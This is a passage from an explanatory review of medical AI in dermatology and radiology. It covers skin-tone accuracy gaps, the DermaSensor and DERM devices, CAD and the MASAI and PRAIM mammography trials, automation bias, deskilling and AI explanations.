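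| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 69% | 23% |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 4% overall | 4% overall |

On dark skin, DeepDerm had an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing. HAM10000 had the highest AUC of the three classifiers but detected almost no cancers, because it used a cut-off that worked on its original images but labelled nearly everything in the new set as benign.

All three programs also did much worse on light skin than their original scores suggested. One reason is that doctors had found every lesion in the set suspicious enough to biopsy, so the benign ones were harder than usual to tell from cancer. Another is that the set included uncommon diseases. When Daneshjou and colleagues removed these, scores rose and ModelDerm's gap in AUC between light and dark skin disappeared, perhaps because its training images included Asian as well as white patients. DeepDerm still caught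 71% of cancers on light skin and 31% on dark skin.

Three training methods meant to even out performance across groups failed to close DeepDerm's gap. Fine-tuning on diverse images narrowed it, according to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, so the shortage of such images seems to be a large part of the problem.

An earlier analysis, *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* (2019), estimated skin tone from the images and found no clear trend in accuracy across skin tones. But its datasets contained few dark-skinned patients, which made a gap difficult to detect.

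### Doctors' accuracy also varies

Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, tested how well doctors diagnose skin disease with and without help from AI. They showed 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries photographs from a set of 364, covering 46 diseases. Most were rashes and other inflammatory-looking conditions, and one of the main diseases was a rare skin lymphoma. The doctors diagnosed each case from a single photograph, without a patient history or a list of possible answers.

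Dermatologists' leading diagnosis was right 27% of the time, and primary-care doctors' was right 14% of the time. These figures are low mostly because the task gave doctors so little information. On dark skin (types V and VI), dermatologists scored five percentage points lower than on light skin, and primary-care doctors scored three points lower. Both groups were also less likely to recommend a biopsy for the lymphoma on dark skin, which is a more worrying error than misnaming a rash.

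After giving an answer, each doctor saw a suggestion from an AI. The ordinary version of the AI was right 47% of the time. On the eight main diseases, it raised dermatologists' accuracy from 27% to 36% and primary-care doctors' from 13% to 22%. Although it was about equally accurate across skin types, it widened the gap in primary-care doctors' accuracy between light and dark skin by five percentage points. Groh and colleagues found no significant widening among dermatologists. They suggest that primary-care doctors knew less about what they could rule out on dark skin, and so had more trouble judging the AI's suggestions.

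Small design choices also affected accuracy. When Groh and colleagues moved the button for replacing the leading diagnosis from the top of the list to the bottom, dermatologists' accuracy with AI fell by 12 points, which was more than the AI had raised it.

### Has the gap narrowed?

The newest comparison by skin tone, *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), covers several foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. DermLIP and MONET were built for dermatology, and DINOv3 is a general-purpose vision model trained on natural images. The comparison also includes an older type of network trained only on skin cancers. The researchers left the models' weights unchanged and trained a simple classifier on the numbers that each model produced for an image.

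On the Diverse Dermatology Images, the difference in balanced accuracy between the best and worst skin-type groups was 0.10 for MONET, 0.14 for DermLIP and 0.18 for DINOv3. DINOv3 was least accurate on the darkest skin, but the cancer-only network was least accurate on the lightest. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, and the difference between best and worst can't be negative, so chance alone would produce some gap. These results can't show whether the newer models are fair.

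Unfamiliar diseases caused a much larger drop. The cancer-only network scored 0.62 on the cancers and moles it was trained on, but 0.21 on a varied set dominated by eczema, infections and other conditions, where guessing among the seven categories would give 0.14. DermLIP fell less, from 0.52 to 0.36. With only ten labelled examples per category, a simple classifier built on DermLIP reached 0.41. Kunwor and colleagues conclude that developers of tools for poorer countries should worry about the range of diseases at least as much as the range of skin tones. This seems right for general skin clinics, but it is less relevant to a tool that only detects cancer, where a gap of 0.10 would matter a great deal if it were real.

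A December 2025 meta-analysis, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, found that average AUC was still 0.07 lower on darker skin than on light skin. Daneshjou and colleagues found gaps of 0.09 to 0.15 in 2021, but they used a deliberately difficult test set, so the smaller figure is only weak evidence that the gap has narrowed. None of these figures covers general-purpose chatbots.

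### DermaSensor in American primary care

DermaSensor is a handheld device that shines light into a skin lesion and analyses the light that scatters back. The FDA authorised it in January 2024 to help doctors who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer patients aged 40 or over. It is only for lesions the doctor already finds suspicious. The device displays "Investigate Further" or "Monitor", and the doctor decides whether to refer the patient.

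In the main study of 1,005 patients, the device flagged 95.5% of cancers and severely atypical moles, compared with 83.0% for primary-care doctors, according to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN230008*. Its specificity was only 20.7%, compared with 54.2% for the doctors. About one in six of the 1,288 lesions it flagged was a cancer or severely atypical mole. The FDA accepted the low specificity because a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary referral.

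Of the study's 1,005 patients, 128 had skin types V or VI, but only seven were Black. Across types IV to VI there were 12 melanomas or severely atypical moles. The device flagged 10 of them (83%) and the doctors 8. With so few cases, the device's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 98%. Under DermaSensor's label, doctors should rely mainly on their own concern when they refer pigmented lesions in this group. The FDA also required further testing in under-represented groups after the device went on sale (Venkatesh, Kadakia and Gilbert, 2024, *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care*). The main study of MelaFind, an earlier device for dermatologists, included nine lesions on skin of types V and VI.

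In March 2026 the FDA made it easier to sell diagnostic aids for doctors trained in skin cancer. The Federal Register order, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), lets makers use the 510(k) route, but their clinical tests must cover the skin types of the intended patients, and labels must name any groups for whom the device may work less well. Most members of an FDA advisory panel had wanted more information on real-world performance before such a change.

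### DERM in the English NHS

DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, operates much more autonomously. After a GP refers a patient for suspected cancer, staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without a doctor looking at the image. If it labels the lesion as cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case.

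NICE, the body that advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, approved DERM in May 2025 for three years while the company collects more evidence. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) cites company data from NHS services in which DERM caught 97% of cancers and 95% of melanomas. In one study it caught 94.0% of cancers, against 97.0% for dermatologists working from images. In another it caught 96.0%, against 93.8% for dermatologists who saw patients in person, but its specificity was 45.0%, against 77.4% for the dermatologists. The differences in sensitivity could be due to chance.

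The first of those studies had 1% Black participants and the second had none. Company data showed no missed cancers on skin types V and VI. At two NHS trusts, *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* counted 94 lesions with a final diagnosis in this group, including one basal cell carcinoma, one very early carcinoma, and no melanomas. DERM referred both carcinomas correctly, but two cases are too few to estimate how often it would miss cancers on these skin types.

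NICE therefore requires a healthcare professional to check DERM's result for every patient with black or brown skin. The March 2026 update of NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) still rates the evidence for these patients as "limited", and NICE will not recommend routine use without more evidence. The check is sensible, but the professional may also be less accurate on dark skin.

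Better evidence will come slowly because skin cancer is much rarer on dark skin. According to NICE, people from White ethnic groups are 20 to 30 times more likely to get melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma, and Black and Asian patients account for less than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses. England's urgent pathway receives more than 650,000 referrals a year, of which about 6% prove to be cancer. If the 0.5% applies to those cancers, England would have fewer than 200 cases a year in Black and Asian patients for testing classifiers.

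Neither DERM nor DermaSensor can assess the palms, the soles or the skin under the nails. Black and Asian patients are more likely to have suspicious lesions on their palms and soles, so even a precise accuracy figure for these tools would leave out some of the lesions that matter most for these patients.

### Demand for dermatologists

Dermatologists, like radiologists, remain in short supply. The NHS in England had 659 consultant dermatologists and 159 full-time vacancies, according to a 2021 report cited by NICE. In the United States, Venkatesh and colleagues give an average wait of 35 days for an appointment. The shortage so far fits Thrun's expectation that such tools would strengthen specialists, although it has causes that have little to do with AI.

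DERM could discharge around 30% of cases from the urgent pathway, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. In NICE's *Consultation comments and responses*, Skin Analytics said urgent referrals were growing by 11% a year. At that rate, the growth would cancel out the reduction in about three and a half years. Some discharged patients will still need a dermatologist for a condition that isn't cancer and will join the non-urgent queue, which had a backlog of 441,000 appointments in July 2024.

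## What happened when doctors worked with AI

Mukherjee expected machines to help doctors rather than replace them. Radiologists had already tried one such tool, CAD, and his essay reported that they were disappointed with it.

### The record of computer-aided detection

The FDA approved CAD for mammograms in 1998. In 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published results from 43 screening facilities, seven of which had introduced CAD. The biopsy rate rose by 19.7%, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. Detection of invasive cancers fell from 2.98 to 2.63 per 1,000 mammograms, while detection rose for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct that may never spread. But the mammograms read with CAD included only 156 cancers, so chance could explain both changes in detection.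 The evidence for Mukherjee's claim about extra biopsies is therefore strong, but the evidence for his claim about missed invasive cancers is weaker.

Other researchers disputed Fenton's results. A group led by Matthew Gromet found that CAD helped a radiologist working alone catch more cancers and only slightly increased the number of women called back for more tests.

A much larger study supported the sceptics. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared 625,625 digital mammograms read by 271 American radiologists. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without, though the researchers advise caution about that subgroup.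 Radiologists may well dismiss correct marks because they have to dismiss so many false ones. The researchers calculated that even if CAD found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, it would also place 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

CAD spread anyway. In 2001 American radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of screening mammograms for Medicare patients. The experience left many doctors doubtful about computer-aided diagnosis, according to Scientific American's *Rise of Robot Radiologists*.

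### How many doctors use AI now

In a 2024 survey by the European Society of Radiology, 48% of respondents said they used AI, up from 20% in 2018. Only 572 members replied, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to. *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap* surveyed 232 radiologists in Lombardy, Italy, in 2024 and found that about 36% used AI daily. Among users, 30% found it decisive and 27% ineffective. Use is lower in some other specialties that rely on images. In *Global perspectives of ophthalmologists on artificial intelligence adoption in clinical practice*, 7.2% of eye doctors reported regular use and 24.4% occasional use.

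England's National Health Service was slow to introduce AI for chest imaging, even with dedicated funding. In July 2023 NHS England launched a £21 million fund to bring AI for chest X-rays and CT scans to 66 hospital trusts. The tools mainly move urgent cases up the queue and point out possible abnormalities. Hospitals were supposed to start using them in December 2023, but only 24 trusts had started by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025, according to Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*.

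Most of the delay came from buying and setting up the software, and had little to do with how well it read scans. Each trust had its own computer systems and approval process. Suppliers that lost the bidding challenged the decisions, and some members of the selection panels doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Staff also had little time for training because their departments were overworked, which was the problem the programme was meant to relieve.

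Cost and training are problems elsewhere too. *Artificial Intelligence Integration in Radiology in Saudi Arabia* (Alamoudi and Abdallah, 2026) found that staff liked the idea of AI more than they felt ready for it, and named cost and weak digital infrastructure as leading barriers. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey cited by Knowable Magazine, more than a quarter of doctors had received no training about AI and only 11% had received a lot. Liability may also make doctors more cautious. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors using AI, cites a September report that the body handling negligence claims for the English NHS has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

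### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that AI helps comes from reading mammograms, the task on which CAD failed. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University explains.

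Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. They also did 44% fewer readings with AI, which implies that nearly nine in ten of those mammograms had only one reader.

Some cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them doesn't prove that women are better off. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one, and which tend to be more aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

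The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the interval-cancer rate by more than 20%. The trial narrowly met that target, since the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Because that range includes an increase, the trial did not establish the 12% reduction described in news coverage.

The sensitivity figures also need careful interpretation. They are the percentage of cancers found at screening, out of all those found then or in the interval afterwards. That total was about 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.76 without, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers. The extra 1.2 per 1,000 must be mostly cancers that had not yet been found in the other group. Some of them would have been found at the next screening, perhaps at a worse stage. Others might never have harmed the patient, but finding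 them raises measured sensitivity just as much as finding dangerous ones. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes as a sign of benefit. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, so it can't show whether finding the additional cancers helped patients overall.

A Barcelona radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) points to other limits of the trial. It tested one AI system in one country, its radiologists had moderate to high experience, and it recorded no data on ethnicity. It is still far better evidence than there ever was for CAD.

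### Studies from ordinary practice

The German PRAIM study was larger but less rigorous. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each chose case by case whether to use Vara's AI software. The software tagged about 57% of mammograms as normal. If a radiologist using it judged a mammogram in the most suspicious 1.5% to be normal, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

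With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, a gain of 17.6%. They called back about the same number of women. But 0.6 of the extra 1.0 per 1,000 was DCIS, which is non-invasive, and chance could explain the rise in invasive cancers. The radiologists could also choose when to use the AI software, which distorted the comparison. Some used it for mammograms it tagged normal and switched to their old software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom worked for Vara, the software's maker, corrected for this statistically, which raised the gain from about 8% to 17.6%. Their checks support the method, but a result that depends so much on an adjustment is weaker than one from a randomised trial.

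AI can also draft reports for radiologists to edit. In 2025 Jonathan Huang and colleagues at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago published a study of one such system in *JAMA Network Open*. They compared 11,980 X-rays reported with AI drafts to the same number reported without them. Reports took an average of 160 seconds with a draft and 189 without, a reduction of about 16%. When other radiologists reviewed a sample of 800, they found no difference in accuracy. The researchers didn't assign the X-rays at random, so part of the time saved could have another cause.

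| Study | Who still reads the image | Result with AI | Effect on human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One radiologist for most mammograms, two for the riskiest | 6.4 cancers found per 1,000, against 5.0 | 44% fewer readings |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists, at least one using AI | 6.7 per 1,000, against 5.7 | No readings removed |
| Northwestern | One radiologist, editing a draft | Similar accuracy | About 16% less time per report |

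Only MASAI removed human readings from patients' actual care. Its software partly replaced radiologists by deciding which women did not need a second reading, though at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal, reading work would have fallen by 56.7% and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. Of the 1,679 cancers found by radiologists using AI, 20 were in those mammograms and would have been missed. Vara's new European certificate allows this way of working, but PRAIM's evidence for it comes from this estimate rather than from actual care.

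British researchers made a similar calculation for Google's mammography AI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation in which the AI replaced the second reader, cutting reading time by 32% and raising detection by 17.7%. The team then ran the software at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, and had to reset its cut-off because the new mammograms differed too much from the earlier ones.

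### Why a good doctor and a good AI may not add up

Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave Knowable Magazine a hypothetical example in which an AI detects 95% of the nodules on chest CT scans and radiologists detect 90%. The radiologist will still catch some of the 5% that the AI misses, which is a reason not to use the AI alone.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 nodules, the AI misses 50 and the radiologist misses 100. If their misses are independent, the radiologist also misses a tenth of the AI's 50, so only 5 nodules (0.5%) escape both. That benefit is lost if the radiologist always defers to the AI, and so misses 50, or always ignores it, and so misses 100. The misses are also unlikely to be independent, since a faint nodule is hard for anyone to see. If the radiologist misses all 50 nodules that the AI misses, the pair does no better than the AI alone.

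Following up every patient flagged by either the radiologist or the AI also increases false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, independently, 19% of healthy patients will need more tests. The radiologist therefore has to reject the AI's mistakes while accepting its correct findings, often without knowing how the AI reached either.

In a 2023 working paper, Nikhil Agarwal, an economist at MIT, and colleagues described an experiment in which professional radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's estimated probabilities, and with or without the patient's history. The history made their diagnoses more accurate. The AI's estimates made no difference on average, because they helped when the AI was confident and hurt when it was unsure. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated its opinion as separate evidence,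 even though both opinions came from the same image and were likely to share mistakes. The researchers concluded that unless doctors can correct these errors, it is usually better to give a case to the AI alone or to a doctor alone than to a doctor assisted by AI. This directly challenges Mukherjee's idea of doctors working with AI.

Other experiments found the opposite error, automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

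| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts accepted many of the wrong suggestions. The size of the effect in a clinic is unknown, because the researchers had made up the suggestions, no patient was at risk, and real products are wrong far less often.

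An AI can also mislead doctors by failing to flag a cancer. In a study of ten NHS breast-screening readers, median sensitivity for cancers that the AI had missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The test included unusually many AI errors, but Lehman and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with CAD in ordinary practice, which suggests that the problem is real.

Radiologists seem able to accept a tool's wrong answers or reject its right ones, depending on how much they trust it. Nina Kottler, a radiologist who oversees AI at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, suggests tracking how often each radiologist agrees with the tool. If a tool is 95% accurate and a radiologist accepts 99% of its answers, a colleague should talk to them about relying on it too much. General training in AI may not prevent this. In one trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse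 when a language model gave them deliberately wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

Another remedy is to have the doctor decide first. PRAIM's safety net did this, and so did the NHS chest programme, where staff were to look at the AI's result only after making their own assessment. Mukherjee proposed something similar in 2022. But this approach saves little time, because the doctor still does all the reading.

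Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose difficult written cases and gave half of them access to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, barely above the 74% for doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a later trial by the same group, which tested decisions about treatment and follow-up, doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it. Models have improved enormously since GPT-4, but doctors won't learn when to trust a model just because it is better.

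Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its advice is easy to check. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in seconds, but checking a fluently written diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. This would explain why the screening trials went well and Goh's diagnosis trial did not, though nobody has tested the idea directly.

### Whether doctors lose skills

The only direct evidence Sánchez found on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI that highlights possible growths helps them find more. In one randomised trial, doctors using AI found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors working without it.

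Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied how well 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres worked without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after. Such a large and rapid fall among experienced doctors would be alarming if AI had caused it.

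There are good reasons to doubt that AI deskilled the doctors. The study was not randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382, and that tired doctors may have found less. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below their unaided rate before AI. Randomised trials show that such software helps, so something else had probably changed as well. The study justifies running a better one with longer follow-up, but it is not yet proof of deskilling.

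Beginners may be at greater risk than experts. Kay Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, uses the term "never-skilling" for trainees who never develop an ability because AI does the hard part from the start. This is nearly the same as Mukherjee's spell-checker worry. So far it is supported only by argument, because nobody has followed trainees with and without AI until they practiced independently. Wu recommends that trainees read each scan before they see the AI's answer.

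Some doctors think the fear that AI will erode their skills is overdone. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, told Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, that he had once worried that surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic operations would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they no longer need to. The comparison works less well for reading scans, because doctors still need that skill as long as they are responsible for catching the AI's mistakes.

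### Explanations and discovery

Hinton and Mukherjee both worried that deep-learning systems cannot provide explanations for their predictions. Developers have tried to add them, for example with a heat map showing which parts of an image influenced the prediction. These explanations are usually approximations that a second program computes after the prediction, and different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

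In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps explaining an AI's predictions help clinicians. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A good AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. A deliberately biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. Some of the biased AI's heat maps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians, but showing the heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm.

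Doctors can't detect some of a model's failures from individual patients, even with a good explanation for each prediction. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. To detect such failures, hospitals have to compare a model's predictions with what happened to large numbers of patients.

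There is hardly any evidence for or against Mukherjee's last fear, that doctors who let AI do the looking will make fewer discoveries. In a few cases, AI has prompted new questions. In 2021 Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a network on knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients reported, rather than how severely a doctor would grade their arthritis. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients, even those with the same grade. The standard grade accounted for 9% of the overall difference in pain between Black patients and others, and the network's score accounted for 43%, so the X-rays contained signs related to pain that the usual grading leaves out. The network's score did not show what those signs were or why they would be painful, and Mukherjee expected doctors to keep doing the work of finding that out.

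No comparable study has measured whether doctors who use AI notice fewer unusual things. The Polish study counted a familiar type of growth, and the mammography trials counted cancers. A decline in chance observations would be hard to detect with either method, because hospitals don't record the unusual things that doctors miss.
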